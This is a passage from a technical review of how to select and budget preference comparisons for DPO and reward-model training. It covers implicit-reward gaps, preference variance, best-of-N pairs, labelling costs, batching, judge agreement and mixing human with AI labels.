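With a consistent judge, every pair with a predicted gap of zero gives the same strong push, however small the true gap is. PairRM is consistent because its scores alone determine the labels, so the rule that selected the smallest predicted gaps lost nothing on near-ties. With a Bradley-Terry judge, a pair whose true gap is also small gives almost no push on average, because nearly half of its labels favour the worse response. A majority vote would need about 270 labels on that one pair to identify the better response with 95% reliability.

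Human labels are closer to those in the Bradley-Terry column, because people often disagree about responses of similar quality. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated every label as equally expensive, although close pairs may take people longer to judge. Their rule may therefore work less well with human labels than with PairRM's.

The same formula may explain why training on pairs with the largest predicted gaps did harm. If those gaps averaged about 2, the policy gave the response it ranked higher an 88% chance of winning. That response actually won 63% of the time, so the average push was 0.63 − 0.88 = −0.25. Training on such pairs would mostly make the policy less confident in preferences it already has. Yang and colleagues instead explain the harm as overfitting to pairs the policy is already confident about.

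Muldrew and colleagues got good results by selecting pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward, which seems to contradict these findings. Yang and colleagues point out that those earlier experiments used very few labels and started from a model without preference tuning, so stronger updates could help more. Yang and colleagues started from a policy that had already been through one round of DPO. Wide predicted gaps also help when the policy ranks the two responses in the wrong order, as in the bottom row of the table.

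A separate reward model usually estimates the true gap between two responses better than the policy does, which helps explain why choosing pairs with wide gaps worked for Melikidze and colleagues. Among eight responses from one policy, the widest gap in implicit reward can easily come from estimation error.

### Prompts whose responses differ

The difference between true and predicted gaps also matters when choosing prompts. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) score each prompt by its preference variance, the variance of the predicted win probability over pairs of responses to that prompt. This variance is near zero when all the responses are about equally good, and it cannot exceed 0.25. To estimate it, they sample five responses from the starting policy and predict the win probabilities with a separate reward model, so the score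 needs no new labels.

The size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is provably at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, so dividing the variance by eight halves the limit. A prompt with low variance therefore always produces a small update, but a prompt with high variance can produce a small one too.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that DPO could never take its first step. Its limit depends on the variance of the policy's implicit rewards, which are all zero at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, so the limit is zero too. The argument makes more sense if the judge's win probabilities are used instead. When all predicted gaps are zero, the push on a pair is the judge's probability of picking A minus 0.5, so prompts with only near-ties give small average updates. A second theorem, which uses the reward model's variance, avoids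 the problem by adding terms for the disagreement between the reward model and the policy.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on the highest-variance half of the prompts, a random half and the lowest-variance half. For each prompt, they paired the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. With prompts from Chatbot Arena, the length-controlled win rates were 36.2% for the high-variance half, 33.6% for the random half and 32.9% for the low-variance half. With UltraFeedback prompts, they were 36.2%, 34.9% and 34.8%. When the policy was Mistral 7B, the high-variance half beat the random half by 3.4 points with Chatbot Arena prompts but by only 0.2 with UltraFeedback prompts.

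Preference variance also outperformed ranking prompts by the largest reward difference between any two responses, by 0.4 to 2.1 points across two datasets and three reward model sizes. A single badly scored response can create a large maximum difference, whereas the variance depends on all the pairs. Both rules favour prompts whose responses are clearly unequal, so these results support choosing prompts with wide true gaps in response quality.

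### What best-of-N pairs leave uncompared

Another way to get clearly unequal pairs is to sample N responses, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst response or a random one from the same group. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what a reward model learns from such pairs. With a larger N, the better response in a pair wins more reliably, but some kinds of responses are almost never compared.

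Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, each 25% of the time. A is the best, followed by B, C and D. The probability that a given response y is the best of N samples is

P(y is the best) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

where F(y) is the probability that one sample is no better than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it is strictly worse. For B, these are 0.75 and 0.5, so B is the best of two samples with probability 0.5625 − 0.25 = 0.31, and the best of eight with probability 0.10.

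The mathematics is simplest if the rejected response is a fresh random sample. B can then win its group and face A, in which case the data wrongly record B as better than A. After discarding cases where a response meets itself, we get these figures:

| Pair | Share of comparisons, N = 2 | Share of comparisons, N = 8 | Better response wins, N = 2 | Better response wins, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
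| A and B | 25% | 33% | 58% | 90% |
| B and C | 17% | 3% | 63% | 96% |
| C and D | 8% | 0.1% | 75% | 99.6% |

With N = 8, the labels for each pair are much more consistent, so the reward model learns wider gaps. But only about one in 1,000 comparisons is between C and D, compared with 83 when N is 2. Comparisons with A can't easily make up for this, because A beats C 99.6% of the time and D almost always. The effect is even stronger when the rejected response is the worst of the same eight, with about 80% of comparisons between A and D and only four in 1,000 between B and C.

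Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned gap between two responses grows roughly in proportion to N. They call the opposing quantity connectivity, which measures how well errors on the test comparisons would show up in the training comparisons. It can shrink exponentially as N grows. In their bound on the reward model's accuracy, the error term is proportional to

1 / (N² × connectivity)

Increasing N therefore helps until the loss of connectivity outweighs the wider gaps.

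This coverage matters for a preference classifier if its test set includes pairs like C and D. It matters less for a policy that has mostly stopped generating C and D, since confusing them would hardly change its output. The theory therefore suggests why clearly unequal pairs might improve generated text without improving classification. However, the paper tests only reward models and leaves the effect on policies to future work.

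In the artificial experiment, larger values of N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. With real prompts from UltraFeedback and responses from Llama 3.1 8B, N = 2 eventually matched the larger values but never did better. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less in this experiment because the test comparisons did not cover all responses evenly.

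The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce, but it counts each finished pair as one label, however many judgements it took to find the best response. It says that finding the best response takes at most log₂ N pairwise comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, and the number of matches is N − 1. On UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The N = 16 set takes 30,720 pairwise judgements and the N = 2 set takes 8,192, so N = 2 needs fewer judgements as well as fewer generated responses. A large N saves money on labelling only if a judge can pick the best of many responses almost as quickly as the better of two, which is more plausible for images than for long answers.

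The paper also recommends adjusting the mix of candidate responses. The learned gap between two responses grows faster with N when more of the candidates fall between them in quality. A safety classifier has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, so candidates that are mediocre but not obviously dangerous should help it most. In an experiment with the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, sampling more low-scoring responses raised accuracy, and sampling more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially.

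### Filtering by gap after the judge has rated

Once a judge has rated the responses, a developer can keep only the pairs whose ratings differ widely. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tests how wide the gap should be. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes several responses to each prompt, GPT-4o adds one, and GPT-4o then rates them all from 0 to 6. DPO training uses pairs whose ratings differ by at least a chosen margin, and the cycle runs three times.

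| Minimum rating gap | Pairs kept | Average rating of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13% |

The untuned model scored 31.71% on the same test, so training on 1,815 pairs gave about as much improvement as training on 148,764. At 32 pairs per update, the smaller set takes about 57 updates instead of 4,650, not counting pairs reused from earlier rounds. A gap of 3 gave the highest win rate, but each setting had only one run, and the differences are too small to identify a best gap.

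Other studies found that a small set of pairs with wide gaps was enough. Lee and colleagues selected the 5,000 pairs, out of 16,500, with the largest rated differences in reasoning quality. On hard mathematics, policies trained on these pairs scored within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set. Guo and colleagues trained on only the tenth of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance, using the dataset's original labels. The length-controlled win rate was 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe those labels as human, but Tsai and colleagues say GPT-4 produced them.

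None of the three comparisons includes a random set of the same small size. A random 5,000 pairs might also have matched the full 16,500, and then the result would show only that the full set was larger than necessary. Guo and colleagues did include a random half in their test with half of the prompts, and the selected half had a modest advantage over it.

Filtering by margin, however, does not reduce the number of ratings needed. The procedure that Tsai and colleagues used rates six responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, so a full run takes about 384,000 ratings whatever the margin. If only 1,815 pairs remain after filtering, that is more than 200 ratings per pair. Selecting by preference variance avoids this, because it uses a reward model to choose the prompts before anyone labels the pairs.

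### Using close pairs that already have labels

A project that has already labeled close pairs may still be able to use them. Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which trains with DPO on the pairs with wider rating gaps, from widest to narrowest, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from pairs with a gap below 0.5. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs fell below that threshold.

The switch is meant to avoid likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected response's falls by 10, the loss still improves. Similar responses share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. Supervised fine-tuning raises the preferred response's probability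 directly.

With LLaMA-3-8B, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.37% with ordinary DPO to 14.42%, but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 20.4% to 16.6%. The abstract's claim of consistent improvement over DPO therefore doesn't hold for this model. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. Moving every pair with a gap below 1.5, about half the dataset, to supervised fine-tuning reduced the AlpacaEval 2 score to 3.80%, almost the same as before preference tuning.

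MixDPO doesn't make close pairs worth labeling. Its supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred response, and when two responses are nearly equal in quality, the other one might work just as well. Comparing MixDPO with a version that picks one of the two at random would show whether the labels on those pairs helped.

### Which pairs each condition favours

The best choice depends on who writes the responses, who labels them and what the labels are for.

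| Condition | Pairs to favour | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A preference-tuned policy writes the responses, and a consistent model labels them | Smallest gap in implicit reward | A direct test with one policy and one judge |
| The policy has had no preference tuning, and the budget is a few hundred labels | Largest gap in implicit reward, after a first random batch | Gains on two small policies, but failures in later tests |
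| Models of very different ability write the responses, and the goal is better text | Widest gap according to a reward model, or a strong model against a weak one | Several studies, all with automatic judges |
| People label the pairs, and the goal is better text | Small gap in implicit reward but a wide gap according to a separate reward model | Theory only |
| A reward model has to rank responses of every quality | Random pairs, or another mix that includes middling responses | Theory and artificial data, with weaker support on real prompts |
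| The pairs already have ratings, and DPO will use them | Wide rated gaps | Several studies, most without a random set of equal size |

The recommendation for human judges combines two estimates that the experiments here used separately. The implicit reward would identify pairs that the policy hasn't learned to rank, and the reward model would exclude those on which people are likely to disagree. If no reward model covers the subject, several people could label a small random batch to show how often they disagree on close pairs before the project pays for many such labels.

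## Planning a collection under a fixed labelling budget

A labelling budget has to cover training labels, generated responses, test comparisons and the work of building a selection rule, so a rule can reduce the number of labels needed and still increase the total cost.

### What a label costs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the data behind a family of public reward models, estimates that labelling each comparison cost $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the authors, spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each one. At $0.70 per label, $7,000 buys 10,000 labels.

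Let c be the price of a label, g the price of generating one response, m the number of responses per prompt, and s the computing cost of scoring the pairs. If each prompt gets one label, random selection costs c + 2g per label and active selection costs c + mg + s. Active selection breaks even when it reduces the number of labels by

required saving = ((m − 2)·g + s) / (c + m·g + s)

In the thirty-model experiment by Melikidze and colleagues, a response took about 1.2 GPU-seconds on average, or a tenth of a cent at $3 per GPU-hour. Long answers from a commercial model can cost much more. The table gives the required saving with eight responses per prompt. It leaves out s, which was about 0.2 cents per label in that experiment.

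| Price of a label | Responses at $0.001 each | Responses at $0.01 each |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 5.6% | 33% |
| $0.70 | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| $3.00 (an invented price for an expert) | 0.2% | 1.9% |

Generating extra responses is therefore a small expense unless labels are very cheap. Engineering time can be a larger one. If the selection system takes an engineer one week, at an assumed cost of $4,000, a $7,000 project has to save 57% of its labels to recover that cost, which is more than the 33% that BAL-PM saved on Reddit summaries. A $700,000 project would need to save only 0.6%.

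These sums hold only if every label costs the same, but a selection rule may pick comparisons that take longer to judge. Suppose random comparisons take a minute each, selected ones take 90 seconds, and the project pays by the hour. Then 6,667 selected labels cost as much as 10,000 random ones, so needing a third fewer labels saves no money. A project can check for this by timing its judges on a small batch of each kind.

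### Rounds and batches

Labelling at this scale needs many people working in parallel, as Melo and colleagues point out, so projects collect labels in batches instead of retraining after each label. According to Yang and colleagues, the developers of Llama 2 and Claude collected human preferences in weekly batches. At one batch a week, 10,000 labels take four weeks in batches of 2,500 and 20 weeks in batches of 500.

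With larger batches, the rule selects comparisons using older estimates. The first batch is the extreme case, because there are no labels to base estimates on. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, measured the harm from poor early estimates. They collected six rounds of 300 labels, the first at random, and trained small models on those first labels to predict later ones. When they skipped this initial training for Llama-3.2-3B, average reward was lower in every round on all three datasets. On a safety dataset, the reduction was largest in the second round and then shrank. It persists for a while after the estimates improve because the badly chosen comparisons remain in the training data.

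Several rounds can also be better than one large one. Yang and colleagues got better results from three rounds of 5,000 labels, each on new responses from the latest policy, than from a single round of training on 30,000 pairs. The three-round version also dropped the half of the prompts with the widest predicted gaps, which may account for part of the gain.

Yang and colleagues then tested how to divide a budget among three rounds. Every schedule used 30,000 prompts and chose the pairs with the smallest gap in implicit reward. The win rates are against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.

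| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate, PairRM as judge | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

Spending more in the early rounds beat spending more in the later ones with both judges. Yang and colleagues suggest that a better early policy produces better responses for the later rounds. Early spending and equal spending did about equally well, since each judge preferred a different one. With 805 test prompts, chance can move a win rate of 13% by about a point, so even the gap between the first and last rows is weak evidence.

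Their policy had already been through a round of DPO, so its estimates were useful from the start. A project that starts without labels has a reason to keep its first batch small and random, and to make the second batch the largest.

### New comparisons or repeated labels

Melo and colleagues put agreement between labellers at typically 60–75%. To see what this implies for a single label, suppose that every comparison has a usual winner and that each person picks it independently with probability p. Two people then agree with probability

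agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

so 60% agreement corresponds to a p of 72%, and 75% agreement to a p of 85%. A majority vote of three people would pick the usual winner 81% or 94% of the time.

The two extra labels could instead go to two new comparisons, where they usually add more information, as in the earlier D-optimal example. Labelling new comparisons is therefore better for training unless the candidate pool has little variety left.

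Repeated labels are more useful for finding out why people disagree. If two people agree on 70% of comparisons, it could be because each person picks the more popular response 82% of the time on every comparison, or because 60% of the comparisons are coin flips and everyone agrees on the rest. In the second case, a rule that avoids ties could save a lot of money. Three labels per comparison can't distinguish the two cases, because all three people agree 55% of the time in both. With five labels, everyone agrees on 36% of comparisons in the first case and 44% in the second.

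Repeated labels also help to identify careless judges. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains why such judges are hard to identify when the labels are preferences. There is usually no true label to check against, since people can legitimately disagree, and the quality of the tuned model is a delayed and noisy measure of any one person's effort.

Selecting close pairs makes it harder to detect judges who click at random. If careful judges pick the usual winner 85% of the time, about 16 checks are enough to distinguish a careful judge from someone clicking at random, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. If careful judges pick it only 55% of the time, the same test takes about 1,100 checks. A project that selects close pairs should therefore include some easier comparisons for checking its judges.

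### What to ask the judge

The judge spends most of the time reading, so a more detailed answer may take little longer to give. The extra detail is only worth collecting if the training method can use it.

The simplest addition is a tie option. The Rao-Kupper model extends the Bradley-Terry model with a threshold t, so that A wins with probability σ(gap − t), B wins with probability σ(−gap − t), and the rest are ties. With t = 0.5, equally good responses tie 24% of the time, and responses with a true gap of 2 tie 11% of the time. A tie is evidence that the gap is small, whereas forcing a choice would record a nearly random winner. But the ordinary DPO loss requires a winner, so a project using it has to discard ties or change the loss. A selection rule that favours close pairs would produce many ties.

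Judges can also say how strongly they prefer the winner. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use such ratings from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two preference datasets from Nvidia. One version of their loss is

loss = −log σ( (gap − τ·k) / q )

Here the gap is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, k is the rated strength of the preference, τ sets how much that strength affects the loss, and q is a scale learned for each prompt. If τ and q are both 1 and the gap is 2, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference (k = 1) and 1.31 for a strong one (k = 3), so training pushes the two rewards further apart when the preference is strong.

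A version that also corrects for response length beat ordinary DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, with a Skywork reward model as the judge. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. These gains combine the effects of the strength ratings, the learned scale and the length correction, so they don't show how much the ratings contributed.

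The learned scale q is meant to allow for prompts on which judgements are less certain, but most prompts in these datasets have only one labelled pair. Khorasani and colleagues prove that one pair can't determine a prompt's scale, so they estimate it by pooling similar prompts. Several pairs per prompt can determine the scale if the margins are not just differences between fixed scores for the responses. For example, suppose A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1. If A beats C by 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 explain all three margins, and the scale remains unknown. If A beats C by only 1, no set of scores fits, so the three pairs can determine the scale. The theorem applies to exact model quantities, though, and real ratings are much noisier.

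A third format lets the judge reject both responses. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that an ordinary comparison shows which response is better but not whether either is good enough. They give the option to reject a fixed reward of zero, so that

P(judge picks A) = e^R(A) / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

P(judge rejects both) = 1 / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The judge rejects both responses 4% of the time if their rewards are 3 and 2, and 67% of the time if they are −1 and −2. The reward gap is 1 in both cases, so the two pairs would look the same in ordinary comparisons.

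This information is especially useful for best-of-N sampling, which otherwise returns an answer even when all N are bad. In Rho and Lee's experiment with film reviews, ordinary best-of-N let through more than twice as many unacceptable answers at N = 32 as at N = 1. Generating responses in small groups, and returning one only if its reward passed a threshold, reduced these failures by 70%. With settings chosen for speed, the same method was 22% faster than the baseline. HelpSteer2's judges could also mark both responses as invalid, but its developers used that label only to remove comparisons.

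Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the data after labelling. Suppose judges reject both responses 10% of the time, and a developer resamples the labels until rejections make up half of them. By Rho and Lee's formula, every learned reward falls by 2.2, so a response with a true reward of 2 looks unacceptable. Choosing comparisons before labelling avoids this bias, because the choice doesn't depend on the labels.

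### Combining comparisons with direct ratings

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study a related problem, in which a project can buy either direct ratings or cheaper comparisons. Two AI models estimate a quantity, such as how polite a request is. A person can either rate the request directly or say which estimate is closer to the truth. If a direct rating costs ρ times as much as a comparison, the budget B requires

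ρ · (number of direct ratings) + (number of comparisons) ≤ B

If a direct rating costs five times as much as a comparison (ρ = 5), a budget equal to the cost of 10,000 comparisons (B = 10,000) could buy 1,000 direct ratings and 5,000 comparisons. The method first uses a small set of direct ratings to predict how much a rating or a comparison would reduce the error of the final estimate. It then sets the probability of buying a rating, a comparison or nothing for each item.

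A project provably can't replace all its direct ratings with comparisons, however cheap comparisons are. If models estimate politeness at 3 and 4 and a person says that 4 is closer, the true value could be 4 or 9. As the share of direct ratings approaches zero, the variance of the final estimate grows without limit. Whether comparisons are worth buying in addition to direct ratings depends on how much information they add for their price.

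Dong and colleagues report that their allocation clearly beat simpler ones on a dataset of online requests. They derived each comparison from the human rating, so their comparisons had no label noise, and they were estimating a statistic rather than tuning a language model. Their result therefore doesn't show which mix is best for DPO, which needs only reward gaps. The result matters more for a model that has to judge whether a response is good enough, since comparisons alone can't determine that.

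### Sending comparisons to people or models

A project can also have people label some comparisons and a model label the rest. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025) proposes learning which comparisons to send to each. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) divides the labelling in the same way for users with different tastes. A small model predicts from a user's profile which response that user would prefer, and a limited number of labels from the users themselves then replace some of these predictions.

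The rule estimates how wrong each prediction is likely to be:

expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

where p is the small model's probability that the user prefers A, and μ is the average probability from three larger models. If p and μ are both 0.5, the expected error is 0.25. If p is 0.9 and μ is 0.3, it is 0.57. The rule therefore gives priority to confident predictions that the larger models contradict, whereas label entropy would give priority to the tie.

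Ding and colleagues tested the rule on four collections of simulated users, with true labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI labels for the rest. They trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on these labels and measured how well it predicted preferences in new comparisons. Their rule achieved 75–86% of the improvement from using all true labels instead of all AI labels, compared with 50–59% for BAL-PM and 40–49% for label entropy.

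The differences are small in absolute terms, although they look large as percentages. The rule scored only 0.30 to 0.52 points higher than BAL-PM on a 100-point scale, so replacing every AI label can't have added more than a few points. The AI labels also came from the same 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers then tuned. Labels from the three larger models would have been a stronger baseline.

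The study also tested generated text by having thirteen people rank responses from four policies by how well they suited a user's profile, without knowing which policy wrote them. The policy trained with the rule's labels had an average rank of 2.30, where 1 is best, compared with 2.75 for random selection, 2.65 for label entropy and 2.31 for the policy trained entirely on true labels. The policy trained entirely on true labels came first more often, 38% of the time against 27% for the rule. With 128 rankings, the results support the rule over random selection but can't show that 20% of the labels is as good as all of them.

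*Skywork-Reward-V2* relies on models much more heavily. People verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, which would cost between $50,000 and $350,000 at the paper's prices, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the initial set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated data kept improving it. The paper credits the human work with most of the gains, but the largest gains came during the automatic stage. Repeating the process with less human verification would show how much of it the automatic stage needed.

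### Dividing labels among users and objectives

When labels come from many users, a rule that minimises average error can leave some of them poorly represented. Ding and colleagues therefore multiply the expected error by two weights: a fixed priority for chosen users, and (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1), where U measures how accurate the labels for that user already are and ρ sets how strongly the rule favours users with inaccurate labels. The second weight is the same for all users when ρ = 1, but when ρ = −5 it is 59% larger for a user at U = 0.75 than for one at U = 0.85.

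These weights strongly affected which users received labels but had very little effect on the tuned policy. Doubling the priority of a random tenth of users, with ρ = 1, gave them more than a third of the labels and raised the accuracy measure for their training labels by 9 to 10 points. Across four settings of the weights, each measure of how well the policy predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 points in the two collections tested. Choosing informative comparisons had a larger effect, beating random selection and label entropy by at least 0.37 points.

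Labels may also have to cover several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A budget of 1,800 labels can cover 360 comparisons on all five objectives, or 1,800 comparisons on one objective each. Vu and colleagues choose the pair and the objective together, using the score

score = |q − pₖ| · novelty

where q is the policy's predicted probability that A wins, and pₖ is a separate model's estimate of the probability that the judge picks A on objective k. The difference between them is the expected push of a DPO update. The novelty term is similar to the one in ActiveDPO, but the rule tracks it separately for each objective. If q and pₖ are both 0.5, the score is zero, although the label is as uncertain as it can be.

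Vu and colleagues compared four selection methods, each with 1,800 labels, on every combination of three policies and three datasets. Reward models provided the labels and scored the results. Their own method had the highest average reward in all nine settings. Its clearest gain was on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has two objectives. With Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 10.72 on that dataset, compared with 9.37 for random selection. On the datasets with four and five objectives, it led random selection by 0.09 to 0.65 on scores of about 70 to 80, often no more than the variation between evaluation runs. Random selection scored higher than ActiveDPO in seven of the nine settings and tied with it in one.

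The experiment also tested removing comparisons on which the objectives disagree, and this lowered the average reward in all nine settings. If the judge picks A with probability 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, any single prediction by the policy is off by at least 0.3 on one objective, so there is always an error for a label to correct. Conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the rule's selections on PKU-SafeRLHF and 58–80% on HelpSteer, so excluding them would remove much of the useful data.

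### How human collections chose their comparisons

Large public collections differ in how they spread labels over prompts. The human judgements of Reddit summaries that Melo and colleagues used contain about 177,000 comparisons, with several per prompt. Khorasani and colleagues note that Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and HelpSteer3 often have only one comparison per prompt. Labelling one comparison per prompt covers more subjects for the same money, but researchers who later use those labels to test a selection rule cannot test how it chooses between pairs for the same prompt.

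Christiano and colleagues used active selection with human judges in early work on games and robots, but clear examples are harder to find for language models. The main experiments on text used automatic judges or reused existing human labels. Reused labels can't show whether the selected comparisons take people longer, tire them, or cause more disagreement than predicted. The savings from those experiments are therefore estimates that a project has to check with its own judges.

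### Keeping some of the labels random

Random labels provide that check. The table shows one possible way to divide 10,000 labels, with invented amounts.

| Purpose | Labels |
|---|---|
| Random test comparisons | 1,000 |
| Repeated labels to measure agreement | 300 |
| Judgements between tuned policies | 500 |
| Round 1, random | 1,400 |
| Round 2, one fifth random | 3,000 |
| Round 3, one fifth random | 2,200 |
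| Round 4, one fifth random | 1,600 |

With 1,000 test comparisons and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of the test set, the margin is 8.5 points, so anyone who wants precise results for particular groups needs extra test labels for them.

After the second round, the project can train one policy on 1,400 random labels and another on 1,400 selected ones, and have people compare their responses. With 500 judgements, the margin of error on the win rate is about 4.4 percentage points. This test slightly favours the selection rule, because its choices were based partly on the random labels. If the selected labels still show no advantage, the project can choose pairs at random in the remaining rounds, which also avoids generating and scoring extra responses.

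Random labels are also useful if the project later changes its model, because comparisons that suit one model can work badly for another, as Lin and colleagues found with their two copies of Gemma-2B. So a project that expects to replace its model every few months has reason to choose a larger share of its comparisons at random than one that will use its labels only once.

Choosing a share of the comparisons at random also lets a later team correct for the selection by weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability. If a fifth of the labels in a round come from uniform sampling, every comparison in the pool has at least a fifth of the chance it would have under purely random selection, so its weight is at most five times as large. If a rule always takes the highest-scoring comparisons, the others have no chance of being selected, and no weighting can recover them. The correction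 works only if the project stores each label's selection probability, the model that wrote each response and the judge who compared them.
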